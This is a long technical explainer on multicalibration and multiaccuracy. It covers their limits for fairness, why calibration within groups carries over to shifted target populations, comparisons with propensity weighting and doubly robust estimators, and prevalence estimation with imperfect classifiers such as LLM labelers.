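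The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and because of unequal access, less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the score was well calibrated for cost, since patients with the same score had similar future costs whatever their race. An audit for multicalibration by race, with cost as the outcome, would have found little to correct.

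Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per chronic illness on white patients and $800 on Black patients. A correct prediction of $4,000 then corresponds to four illnesses in a white patient and five in a Black patient. More data and more groups would make the cost predictions more accurate but would not remove this difference.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that unfair data is the most important aspect of algorithmic fairness that multicalibration does not address. They add that unfair data affects any condition that depends only on predictions, outcomes and features, so equal error rates have the same problem. An analyst first has to replace the flawed outcome, for example by predicting illness instead of cost. Multicalibration can then help, because a difference in health between Black and white patients with the same score is an ordinary calibration error.

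### Groups about which the data reveal little

Suppose the lender who gives everyone in a group a score of 0.3 now has records that don't distinguish the creditworthy quarter from the rest, perhaps because the group's members have no credit history. The score is then multicalibrated for any family based on those records, but the lender still refuses the creditworthy members because it lacks the information to identify them. In the earlier case, the lender had that information and ignored it.

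Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may guarantee little when there are too few examples or the attributes are too limited. Correcting the predictor cannot supply the missing information. A lender could instead collect better data, such as records of rent payments, or lend to some members of the affected group to learn who repays. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also accept that preferential treatment may be right even with perfect data, for instance when past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries.

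**Low rates.** Even with good covariates, the same tolerance can protect groups unequally. With a tolerance of 0.02, a predictor may give 0.42 to a group with a rate of 0.40, which is 5 percent too high. It may also give 0.04 to a group with a rate of 0.02, which is double the true risk. A doctor who noticed this might start to disregard the score for the second group. La Cava and colleagues introduced proportional multicalibration in 2023 to limit the error relative to the rate. For members of a group who receive the prediction v and have an average outcome r, it requires

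|r − v| ≤ α · r.

With α = 0.1, predictions may range from 0.36 to 0.44 where the rate is 0.40, but only from 0.018 to 0.022 where it is 0.02.

This stricter protection needs more data. Estimating a rate r with a standard error of a tenth of r takes about 100 × (1 − r)/r people, which is 150 for a rate of 0.40 and 4,900 for a rate of 0.02. The condition also depends on which outcome the analyst counts as 1. If the doctor's score predicted survival instead of death, the doubled risk would be a prediction of 0.96 for a survival rate of 0.98, and this error of only 2 percent would pass.

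### Who chooses the groups

Somebody has to choose the groups in the family, and that choice determines who is protected. Hansen and colleagues point out that almost any imperfect predictor fails on some group, so a critic can always find a violation, and a developer can always avoid one through the choice of family. In their own experiments, they chose groups using recorded features that they expected practitioners to consider sensitive. Barda and colleagues also made such a choice when they set a minimum of 5,000 members, which excluded smaller subpopulations.

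Guy and colleagues reduce the analyst's discretion by generating groups at random. Their program picks a covariate, keeps the people above or below its median, and repeats this with further covariates until about ten people are left. The family includes every group formed along the way. A developer can't easily tailor such a family to a predictor's weaknesses, though the analyst still selects the covariates.

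Groups that the data do not record are harder to protect, but they can benefit from multicalibration when other features carry the relevant information. In the face experiment, the errors for dark-skinned women fell although the auditor had no data on skin colour. The size of the benefit depended on which features the auditor used. The error for dark-skinned women was 12.5 percent with the separate encoding and 17.0 percent with the second-to-last layer of the original network. That network had learned to recognize gender from a largely unrepresentative set of faces, and may have discarded details that the auditor needed.

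An analyst can also guess group membership from other data, for example by inferring ethnicity from surnames and addresses. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) uses such guesses to bound how badly a predictor can violate multiaccuracy or multicalibration on the true groups. For multiaccuracy, if the guess is wrong for a fraction e of the population, the size-weighted errors of the guessed and true groups can differ by at most e, because no single error exceeds 1.

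In the paper's data on incomes from the American Community Survey, the guess of group membership was wrong for 4.4 percent of people when the group was Black adults and for 12.3 percent when it was white women. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population and the guess is wrong for 4.4 percent of people, the average error within the true group could be as large as 0.44 even when the guessed group shows no error. That would require the predictor to be completely wrong, in the most damaging direction, about everyone whose membership was guessed wrongly. If its average bias among those people were 0.1, the average error within the true group would be at most 0.044.

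## Why does calibration within groups carry over to an unknown population?

A planner who needs to know how many hospital beds a district will require has labelled records from the source population, but only the ages and addresses of the district's residents. Statisticians have two standard ways to estimate an average outcome from such data: reweight the source records to resemble the district, or predict each resident's outcome and average the predictions. A predictor that is right on average in enough groups makes the second method nearly as reliable as the first, for many districts at once. This works because a target population is mathematically a weighted group in the source population.

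### Reweighting and imputation

Imagine a pool with equally many people from the source and the target. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that someone in the pool with covariates x comes from the source. The odds

w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x)

are then the density ratio, which measures how much more common the covariates x are in the target than in the source. In the district where 70 percent of residents are urban old, against 25 percent in the source, w is 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 for the urban old and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for everyone else. Weighting the source outcomes by these odds gives

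0.25 × (2.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.52,

the district's true average.

In practice nobody knows w, so the analyst chooses a class Σ of propensity models, most often logistic regressions, and fits a model σ from this class to distinguish source from target by their covariates. The weights are then w\_σ(x) = (1 − σ(x))/σ(x), which are accurate only if σ is.

The other method, imputation, averages a predictor p over the target's covariates, and it depends on p as weighting depends on σ. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) compared the two methods on simulated surveys of volunteers, drawn from a population of 20,000 with four relevant covariates. Weighting worked well when the propensity model contained all four covariates and broke down when it left one out. The same was true of imputation from a regression when the outcome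 model contained all four or left one out.

The methods also differ in who does the work. Weighting needs a new propensity model for every target, and somebody has to combine the target's covariates with the labelled source records. With imputation, an analyst at the source trains the predictor once, and anyone with a list of residents can use it. Kim and colleagues imagine a large medical study whose results hospitals across the country want to apply. With weighting, each hospital would have to adapt the results itself.

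### A population as a weighted group

Write E\_s and E\_t for averages over the source and the target. For any function g of the covariates, E\_t[g(X)] = E\_s[w(X)g(X)], because w converts the source's mix of covariates into the target's. Under covariate shift the true rates p\* are the same in both populations, so the average outcome converts in the same way: E\_t[Y] = E\_t[p\*(X)] = E\_s[w(X)p\*(X)] = E\_s[w(X)Y]. Subtracting this from the imputation estimate gives its error:

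E\_t[p(X)] − E\_t[Y] = E\_s[w(X)(p(X) − Y)].

Every term on the right-hand side except w depends only on the source. Up to sign, the right-hand side is the quantity that multiaccuracy bounds, with w in place of the group function c.

An ordinary group is also a weighted group. If a group makes up a share γ of the source, a target made up only of that group has w = 1/γ for members and 0 for everyone else. Checking the average prediction for urban people is therefore the same as checking the estimate for an entirely urban district. A district that is 70 percent urban corresponds to a weighted group in which each urban person counts 1.4 times and each rural person 0.6 times. An auditor that searches for weighted groups with biased predictions is therefore also searching for populations in which the planner would be wrong.

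### The theorem and its proof

Since the target is unknown during training, the analyst cannot put its odds w into the family of groups. But the analyst can include the odds w\_σ for every model σ in a class Σ. Call this family C(Σ). The remaining mismatch between a model and the true shift is the misspecification error,

Δ(σ) = E\_s|w(X) − w\_σ(X)|.

Kim and colleagues call a predictor universally adaptable for Σ, with slack β, if, for every target population, its imputation error is at most β larger than the error of propensity weighting with the best-fitting model in Σ. Their 2022 theorem is that if a predictor takes values between 0 and 1 and is multiaccurate for C(Σ) on the source with tolerance α, then it is universally adaptable with slack α + Δ(σ), for any target and any σ in Σ.

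The proof takes a few lines. Pick any σ in Σ and split the true odds into w\_σ and the remainder w − w\_σ. The imputation error becomes

E\_s[w(X)(p(X) − Y)] = E\_s[w\_σ(X)(p(X) − Y)] + E\_s[(w(X) − w\_σ(X))(p(X) − Y)].

The first term on the right is at most α in absolute value, because w\_σ belongs to C(Σ) and the predictor is multiaccurate for that family. In the second term, p(X) and Y both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is never larger than 1, and the whole term is at most E\_s|w(X) − w\_σ(X)| = Δ(σ). Therefore

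|E\_t[p(X)] − E\_t[Y]| ≤ α + Δ(σ).

The error of propensity weighting cannot be negative, so adding it to the right side gives the theorem.

The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem because it bounds the predictor's error itself, not just the excess over the error of weighting. By the same reasoning, the error of weighting with σ is |E\_s[(w\_σ(X) − w(X))Y]|, which is at most Δ(σ). Not knowing the target in advance therefore raises the worst-case bound by only α. Since σ is used only in the proof, nobody has to find the model that describes a new district. The predictor is already multiaccurate for all the models.

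### Three districts

The constant predictor of 0.4 has the right average among urban, rural, young and old people in the source. It does very differently in these three districts:

| District | Urban young | Urban old | Rural young | Rural old | True average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% urban, ages balanced in town and country | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70% urban and 70% old, independently | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.432 | 0.40 |
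| 70% urban old | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Dividing each share by 0.25 gives the weights. In the top row they are 1.4 for urban people and 0.6 for rural people, so w is 1.4 times the urban group function plus 0.6 times the rural one. The predictor has no error on either group, so its error weighted by w is also zero. More generally, if w is a sum of group functions with coefficients a₁, a₂, …, the error is at most α(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

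With the groups urban, rural, young and old, age must add the same amount to the weight in town as in the country. In the middle row, being old adds 1.12 in town (1.96 against 0.84) and 0.48 in the country (0.84 against 0.36). In the bottom row, it adds 2.4 in town and nothing in the country. So the family does not cover either district, and in a population of 10,000 the planner would be 320 beds short in one and 1,200 short in the other.

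Adding the four cells to the family corrects all three estimates. Any district's weights are a linear combination of the four cells, and with α = 0 the predictor must match each cell's true rate. With α = 0.01, the error for the bottom district is at most 0.01 × (2.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.04.

Propensity weighting handles the middle district easily because the district's weights are products of one factor for location, 1.4 or 0.6, and another for age. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a sum, so the odds are a product. A logistic regression with one term for location and one for age therefore fits this shift exactly, and weighting gives 0.432. The theorem's family C(Σ) contains the same products, so the constant predictor is not multiaccurate for that family. But an auditor that fits only linear functions of location and age would not detect this. Kim and colleagues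 audited with ridge regressions and decision trees in their experiments, so the theorem applies there only as far as those functions approximate the odds.

In the bottom district the two-term logistic regression is wrong as well. Weighting with it gives about 0.44 instead of 0.52.

A predictor with no violation for any of these logistic odds would still get 0.52. The odds in the four cells are proportional to 1, u, v and uv, where u and v are the factors for urban and for old. If r₁ to r₄ are the predictor's errors in the cells, then r₁ + u·r₂ + v·r₃ + uv·r₄ must be zero for all positive u and v, so every error must be zero. Being right for every strength of shift is much harder than being right for one, and here it also makes the predictor right for a shift outside the class.

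### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on covariate shift when it replaces the target's average outcome with E\_s[w(X)Y]. If old urban residents in the district have a different admission rate from those in the source, this step fails, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the failure.

The populations must also overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target occurs in the source. Otherwise w would be infinite. If the source contains no rural old people, its data cannot bound the error for them. Kim and colleagues say that multicalibration "cannot create information", and that propensity scoring cannot either. The source can include kinds of people who are absent from the target, because they get a weight of zero.

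The analyst has to fix the class of shifts Σ before training. The theorem holds for any target, but if the shift is far from everything in Σ, the term Δ(σ) can be so large that the bound is useless. For the bottom district and the fitted two-term logistic regression, Δ(σ) is about 0.32, although weighting with that model is off by only 0.08. Once the target's covariates are available, an analyst can check Δ(σ) by fitting a more flexible propensity model and seeing how far its odds are from the class, but this doesn't test whether the covariate shift assumption holds.

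Training the predictor doesn't depend on the target population, but using it requires covariates that represent the district. *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (2025) notes this requirement for both weighting and imputation. A residents' list that omits recent arrivals would bias the estimates from both methods. The planner may not need much data, though. If the predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, a random sample of 1,000 residents adds a standard error of only about 0.006. In the four-cell example, the planner needs only the share of residents in each cell, not individual records.

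### Rare groups

Suppose the family consists of ordinary groups, with a size-weighted tolerance α. A target made up entirely of a group with share γ has odds of 1/γ, so its error is at most α/γ. With α = 0.01 and a group that makes up 2 percent of the source, this limit is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. That is useless for a yes-or-no outcome, because guessing 0.5 without any data is also off by at most 0.5. Ye and Li give the general form, in which the error is below α/E\_s[h(X)] if the target's weights are proportional to some function h in the family.

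The theorem's own limit of α + Δ(σ) contains no γ, but the problem reappears as a need for far more data. The odds in C(Σ) can be as large as 50 for such a group, so a tolerance of 0.01 for those odds amounts to a tolerance of 0.0002 for the plain group function.

The stopping rule in Ye and Li's version of MCBoost protects small groups better than the one in Kim and colleagues' earlier version, because it divides each violation by the typical size of the function. With α = 0.01 and a perfect auditor (κ = 1), Ye and Li's guarantee limits the error for the 2 percent group to 0.14.

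Propensity weighting has trouble with rare groups too. With 5,000 source records, an estimate for this group would be based on 100 people and have a standard error of about 0.05. An analyst who does the weighting can see how small that sample is, but a hospital that downloads a finished predictor cannot see the group sizes unless the developer publishes them.

### What full multicalibration adds

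The proof doesn't group people by their prediction, so multiaccuracy is enough for averages, as Kim and colleagues and Deng and colleagues point out. But a correct average can be of little use to anyone except the planner. In the district that is 70 percent urban with balanced ages, the predictor that has the four cells the wrong way round gives the correct average of 0.40, but the residents to whom it assigns 0.6 have a true rate of 0.2.

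Full multicalibration controls the error separately at each predicted value v. The analyst can therefore restrict both sides of the identity for the target error to people with p(X) = v, which shows that the predictor stays approximately calibrated in the target. Suppose the district sends everyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.5 to a special clinic, and the clinic wants to know how many of its patients will need a bed. The clinic's population then depends on the predictions. A multicalibrated predictor has to be about right for this population if the clinic has enough patients, but a multiaccurate one can be entirely wrong, as the example shows. Deng and colleagues need a richer family of functions to obtain accuracy for individual residents.

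### Other scores, groups within the target, and several sources

In 2026 Ye and Li extended the theorem in three directions. One extension replaces the error Y − p(X) with a more general score. For example, a hospital might predict for each patient a length of stay that 90 percent of similar patients will not exceed. The score is then 0.1 if the patient's stay is within the prediction and −0.9 if it is not. If the predictor is multicalibrated for this score on the source, about 90 percent of patients in a new hospital will also stay within their predicted lengths, provided that the family can approximate the odds. The odds need only match a weighted sum of the functions that the auditor fits, rather than a single function, because MCBoost's guarantee extends to sums.

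Ye and Li also ask when calibration within groups carries over to the target population. A correct overall average does not ensure it. In the district with 70 percent urban residents and balanced ages, the constant predictor is right overall, but the average rate is (0.35 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.48 for old people and 0.32 for young people. The predictor was right for old people in the source, where urban and rural residents were equally common. For calibration within a group to carry over to a shifted population, the family has to contain the product of the group function and the odds, here old times urban and old times rural. Ye and Li prove that a predictor that is multicalibrated for all such products on the source is multicalibrated for the groups on the target, with a tolerance that grows as the class fits the true odds less closely.

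When there are several source hospitals, each has its own odds relative to the target. Ye and Li's limit averages the misfit across hospitals, weighted by their shares of the data, and adds a multiple of α that depends on the rarest shift. The limit requires group functions that can differ between hospitals, because errors in two hospitals could otherwise cancel in the pooled data. An analyst can also treat the pooled records as one source. The original proof then applies unchanged, and a kind of person only needs to appear in at least one hospital.

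### Doubly robust and survey estimators

Statisticians had combined weighting and imputation long before 2022. A doubly robust estimator starts from the imputation estimate and adds a correction, the weighted average of the predictor's errors on the source:

E\_t[p(X)] + E\_s[ŵ(X)(Y − p(X))],

where ŵ stands for the estimated odds. With the constant predictor and the true odds of the bottom district, the correction is 0.12 and the estimate is 0.52. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts*, show that for a large class of such estimators the bias is an average product of two errors. In this case it is

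E\_s[(w(X) − ŵ(X))(p(X) − p\*(X))],

which vanishes if either the odds or the predictor is right. In the simulations of Chen and colleagues, the doubly robust estimator accordingly did well whichever one of the two models was wrong. If both are wrong, it can still fail. The constant predictor with the two-term logistic odds gives about 0.46 in the bottom district.

For a multiaccurate predictor, the correction is at most α for every set of odds in the family, so adding it would hardly change the estimate. Plain imputation therefore already behaves like a doubly robust estimator for all these odds at once. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, prove a version of this for average treatment effects and stress that their method never estimates a propensity score. The connection also shows that the 2022 limit is cautious, because p\*(X) can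 replace Y in its second term. If the predictions are within 0.1 of the true rates everywhere, the error is then at most α + 0.1 × Δ(σ). For the bottom district, that reduces the misspecification part from 0.32 to 0.032.

Survey statistics has an even closer relative, the generalized regression estimator, which *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) describes as the standard strategy of national statistical offices. The estimator fits a linear regression to a sample, adds up the fitted values over the whole population, and corrects the total with the weighted errors in the sample. *Model-assisted estimation in high-dimensional settings for survey data* (2020) explains that if the regression has an intercept, the correction is zero and only the fitted values remain. A linear regression fitted by least squares is already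 multiaccurate in its own sample for linear functions of its features, so its average prediction carries over to any target whose odds are linear in those features.

Survey statisticians use "calibration" for a related but different property, which is that the weights on the sampled outcomes reproduce the known population totals of the covariates. The regression estimate is a weighted sum of the outcomes with such weights, which can vary wildly or even be negative. Post-stratification, the special case that estimates each cell's average and weights it by the cell's population share, becomes fragile when many variables define the cells.

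The identity behind the theorem and the idea of averaging predictions both existed before 2022. Kim and colleagues added a guarantee that covers a class of shifts, including nonlinear ones, and applies to a predictor the analyst trains before knowing any target population. They also showed that an algorithm from the fairness literature could produce such a predictor by searching for the groups that matter, without a list of all cells.

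In exchange, the analyst gives up some statistical precision. The 2022 theorem limits the error but doesn't provide a confidence interval. Chernozhukov and colleagues need the target's covariates to estimate the odds. They prove that their estimator is approximately normally distributed in large samples if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough, which gives the analyst a confidence interval. A planner who is interested in a single district and has access to the labelled source records therefore has good reason to estimate the odds and add the correction, even to a multiaccurate predictor.

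## How accurate are the resulting estimates of population averages?

The error limit in the 2022 theorem depends on how well the chosen class of shifts fits the real shift, which an analyst rarely knows in advance. To test the method in practice, researchers need a target population whose outcomes they know. They hide these outcomes, estimate the average from the covariates, and compare the estimate with the true average.

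### Deaths in two health surveys

Kim and colleagues ran their main test on deaths in the United States, using the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES III, 1988–1994; 20,050 adults) as the source and the 1994 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS; 19,738 adults) as the target. Death records showed who in either survey had died within 15 years. The covariates were age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, family income, region, smoking status, health and body mass index.

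The source and target samples differ a lot. People aged 75 or over make up 13.7 percent of the source and 6.8 percent of the target, while white people make up 43 percent of the source and 76 percent of the target. Mortality was 27.67 percent in the source and 17.57 percent in the target, so using the source average to estimate target mortality would give a figure 10.10 percentage points too high.

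Much of this difference comes from the way NHANES III chose its participants. Kim and colleagues applied survey weights, which correct for uneven sampling, to the target but not to the source. Both surveys cover the same country at about the same time, so people with the same covariates probably had similar risks in both. That makes this a favourable test, because the covariate shift assumption is much less certain to hold when a hospital's results are applied to another region.

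Kim and colleagues compared the source average with five other methods. Two used propensity weighting, with either one model for everyone or a separate model for each subgroup. One was a plain random forest, and another was the same forest after MCBoost had corrected it with a ridge auditor. The last was a hybrid, a forest trained on source records that had been weighted to resemble the target. Only the plain and corrected forests were trained without any data from the target. The errors below are in percentage points, and a positive number means the estimate was too high:

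| Group | True rate | Source average | Weighting | Weighting by group | Plain forest | Corrected forest | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Men | 18.77 | 11.80 | 2.51 | 0.91 | −0.34 | 0.11 | −1.34 |
| Women | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 | 5.18 |
| Age 25–44 | 3.86 | 1.84 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
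| Age 65–69 | 45.52 | 3.09 | −4.23 | −5.23 | −3.52 | −1.99 | −5.40 |
| Age 70–74 | 60.03 | 4.21 | −1.36 | 0.47 | −3.02 | 0.61 | −4.07 |
| Age 75+ | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 | −0.25 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −0.66 | −0.52 | −1.30 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 2.84 |

For the whole population, the hybrid's lead over the corrected forest means little, because even a perfect method would miss the observed death rate of 19,738 people by about 0.3 percentage points by chance.

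The subgroups are more informative because each one is a separate target population. Across all 12 subgroups, the average absolute error was 1.1 points for the corrected forest, 1.7 for weighting by group, and between 2.0 and 2.2 for ordinary weighting, the plain forest and the hybrid. The corrected forest was more accurate than weighting by group in seven of the 12, even though weighting by group fits a new model for each subgroup.

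The corrected forest did badly for the youngest adults, estimating their mortality at 3.99 percent when the true rate was 2.23 percent. Even the unadjusted source average was closer. For people aged 25 to 44, both kinds of weighting and the hybrid did better than the corrected forest. People aged 75 or over were the only subgroup for which the correction made the forest worse, increasing its error from 0.51 to 2.19 percentage points.

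The pattern of errors across ages may explain this. The plain forest's estimates were too high for the youngest adults and too low for people between 65 and 74. If age enters a ridge regression as a single number, its correction has to rise or fall steadily with age. A correction that lowers the predictions for the young and raises them for people around 70 then also raises them for people over 75, whose predictions were already about right. The youngest adults make up 14 percent of the source, so an error of 1.76 points among them has a size-weighted value of only about 0.24 points, which can easily fall within a tolerance.

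Age alone also accounts for most of the gap between the surveys. Weighting the source's death rates in the six age bands by the target's age distribution gives an estimate of 20.6 percent, which is 3.0 points too high. This simple calculation removes seven of the ten points, leaving three for the more elaborate methods to reduce.

### Voters and exaggerated shifts

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues made the shift much stronger than usual. They estimated the share of people who had voted in the 2014 US midterm election from Pew Research Center data. The source data were 31,319 interviews with people who had volunteered for online surveys, and the reference sample was 20,000 people from high-quality surveys. The covariates were age, sex, education, ethnicity and census division.

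Kim and colleagues first fitted a propensity model to the volunteer and reference samples and then raised its odds to a power q. If some kind of person is twice as common in the reference sample as in the volunteer sample, the odds are 2, and with q = 3 they become 8. The researchers then created targets by drawing people from the volunteer sample with these odds as weights, so the relation between covariates and voting is the same in source and target. The experiment tests how well the methods work under strong shifts of different forms, but it can't test whether people who volunteer for surveys vote as often as others of the same age and education.

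The propensity model was a logistic regression with one term per covariate, a logistic regression that also had terms for pairs of covariates, or a decision tree. Under all three, the error of the source average grew in proportion to q. Weighting was nearly unbiased even for extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely, especially under the logistic shifts, which is a known problem when a few people receive very large weights. Trimming the weights made the estimates steadier but biased them when the shift was extreme.

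The forest corrected with a ridge auditor had low error, competitive with weighting, and moderately variable estimates. The forest corrected with a tree auditor did well only when the shift came from a tree, and its error was considerable under the logistic shifts.

The theorem helps explain this difference, because an auditor protects against shifts whose odds its functions can approximate. A decision tree gives everyone in a final group the same odds. Raising the odds to the power q changes their values but not the groups, so a tree auditor that finds these groups protects against the shift for any q.

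Under a logistic shift with one term per covariate, the odds are a product with one factor per covariate. A small tree can use only some of the covariates. A sum of many trees could approximate the product, but MCBoost stops once the next tree finds no violation above the tolerance. A ridge regression uses all the covariates at once, but it adds their effects. Suppose that being old and having a degree each multiply the odds by 1.2. Being an old graduate then multiplies the odds by 1.44, while adding the two effects gives 1.40. This approximation gets worse as the shift grows. With q = 4, the product is 4.3 and the sum gives only 3.1. The ridge auditor still did well, which suggests that the forest had few errors left that depended on combinations of covariates.

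An analyst who publishes a predictor for unknown target populations has to choose the auditor before seeing any of these shifts. In this experiment, that choice mattered more than whether to correct the forest.

### Patients in other places and later years

Kapash and colleagues tested medical prediction models under two simulated shifts, one across places and years and one caused by migration. They corrected the models for multiaccuracy on the source and compared average predictions with average outcomes in subpopulations of the target. On average across the two experiments, the correction reduced the mean error by 71.8 percent and the variance between subpopulations by 70.7 percent.

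The result supports the 2022 findings with other data, but it isn't an independent replication, because Omer Reingold is an author of this paper, the 2022 paper and the one that introduced multicalibration. The percentages compare corrected with uncorrected models, so they don't show whether propensity weighting would have done better.

### Counting with an imperfect classifier

The prevalence of a property is the share of a population that has it. Researchers often have to estimate prevalence with an instrument that makes mistakes, such as a diagnostic test or a language model that labels texts. The outcome Y is then the correct label, and the instrument's output is one of the covariates.

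Counting a language model's positive answers can give a wrong estimate of how many cases are really positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognizes 90 percent of true positives (its sensitivity) and 70 percent of true negatives (its specificity). If 20 percent of cases are really positive, the model labels 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42 percent of all cases positive. The two kinds of error cancel only at a prevalence of 75 percent. The count is too high below that prevalence and too low above it.

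One common remedy, the Rogan–Gladen correction from epidemiology, uses the known error rates to estimate the true share of positives from the share the classifier flags: (0.42 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.2. The other common remedy calibrates the classifier's probabilities on labelled data and averages them. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) used both, along with plain counting, to estimate how many of the summaries crowd workers submitted came from a language model.

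Both remedies carry something over from the labelled data to the new population, which for Rogan–Gladen is the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to measure GPT-5.4's error rates in judging whether two items from reviews of scientific papers were similar, then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of these pairs compared two human reviewers, which none of the labelled pairs did, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates still hold for them plausible but untested.

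Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that this assumption fails under covariate shift. Here is an invented example. A language model flags hostile posts, and some posts are in formal language and others in slang. Of the formal posts, 20 percent are hostile, and the model catches 90 percent of these. Of the slang posts, 60 percent are hostile, and it catches only 60 percent of these. It wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless posts of either kind. Half of the source posts are in slang, but in the target 90 percent are:

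| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 40% | 56% |
| Count the flagged posts | 33% | 39% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the source's error rates | 40% | 50% |
| Calibrate on all source posts together | 40% | 43% |
| Calibrate on formal and slang posts separately | 40% | 56% |

The model catches 67.5 percent of hostile posts in the source and 61 percent in the target, although only the mix of formal and slang posts differs. Ordinary calibration also fails, because it assigns every unflagged post the source average of a 19 percent chance of being hostile, when the chance is 3 percent for unflagged formal posts and 40 percent for unflagged slang posts.

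In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the bias of a multicalibrated estimator stayed close to zero. They also estimated employment in the US states from the American Community Survey, and used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both applications. None of the six researchers worked on the 2022 paper, so their evidence is more independent than that paper's. But several of them developed *MCGrad*, the multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of models, and have an interest in its success.

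Linder and colleagues warn that the calibration data should cover the main ways target populations may differ. If all the labelled posts in the example were formal, the analyst would learn nothing about slang. If the posts were mixed but nobody recorded which were in slang, the best available estimate would be the 43 percent from ordinary calibration. Employment is also difficult to estimate, because a local recession can put people out of work in one state while people of the same age and education in another keep their jobs. Calibration on personal characteristics won't account for the recession unless the data contain some indication of it.

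The older Rogan–Gladen correction is the better method if the disease becomes more common and the test's error rates stay the same. For example, if prevalence rises from 20 percent in the source to 50 percent in the target, the instrument with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity gives positive results for 60 percent of people in the target. From this share, Rogan–Gladen correctly estimates a prevalence of 50 percent. In the source, 43 percent of people with a positive test and 3 percent of those with a negative test were ill. Applying these rates to the target gives an estimate of only 27 percent. People with a positive test are more likely to be ill in the target than in the source, which violates the covariate shift assumption, and multicalibration on the source cannot correct this.

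The choice therefore depends on what stays the same between the populations. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) compares methods of estimating prevalence by what each one assumes stays the same. In one of its simulations, the true prevalence was 20 percent, and calibration on at most 2,000 labelled items changed the estimate from 39.7 to 20.4 percent. This estimate was for the population that the labels came from, and an estimate for a new population requires one of these further assumptions.

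*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that calibrates once and then measures prevalence in many experiments on an online service. In one experiment, a language model estimated the prevalence of a category at 3.83 percent in the control group and 3.67 percent in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31). A cheaper model measured both groups every day with the same fixed calibration. Its estimates averaged 0.16 percentage points lower in the treatment group, and the daily differences were consistent enough that the p-value was below 0.001.

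This consistency rules out daily noise but not a calibration error. If the treatment changed the mix of content, and the model was miscalibrated on the content that became rarer, every day's difference would be wrong in the same direction. An error of 4 percent of the prevalence in one group but not the other would be enough to create the whole effect. The researchers applied the same analysis to an experiment in which they expected no change, but this is a useful check only for the content mix in that experiment.

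More accurate guesses about individuals can produce worse population estimates. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) studies a method that guesses voters' race from their surname and neighbourhood. Researchers use such guesses to estimate gaps between racial groups, here one in registration and one in age. Recalibrating the guesses and adding answers from Google's Gemini gave an accuracy of 81.4 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for recalibration alone. Yet every recalibrated version gave more biased estimates of both gaps than the original guesses did.

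This was ordinary recalibration that used neither registration nor age, so the errors in the guesses could still be related to both. The same can happen with a multicalibrated predictor if the quantity of interest depends on a weighting outside the family.

### When some outcomes in the target are known

Sometimes an analyst can obtain outcomes for a small part of the target. A health authority might follow up 200 residents, or somebody might read a few hundred texts from each country. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains a method for studies like these, in which outcomes are expensive and predictions are cheap. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the target's average outcome as

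(average of λ·p(X) over the unlabelled people) + (average of Y − λ·p(X) over the labelled people),

where both groups are random samples of the target. With λ = 1, this is the average prediction plus the predictor's average error in the labelled sample. With λ = 0, the predictions drop out and only the labels count, so the analyst can choose λ according to the quality of the predictor, as *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) explains. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even if the predictor is biased, and that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no higher than that of the labels alone.

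Mozer (2026, *PPI is the Difference Estimator*) points out that survey statisticians have known PPI with λ = 1 since 1976, and that PPI with an adjustable λ corresponds to the generalized regression estimator that statistical offices use. PPI also resembles the doubly robust estimator, except that the errors come from the target itself, so the analyst doesn't need odds or the assumption of covariate shift.

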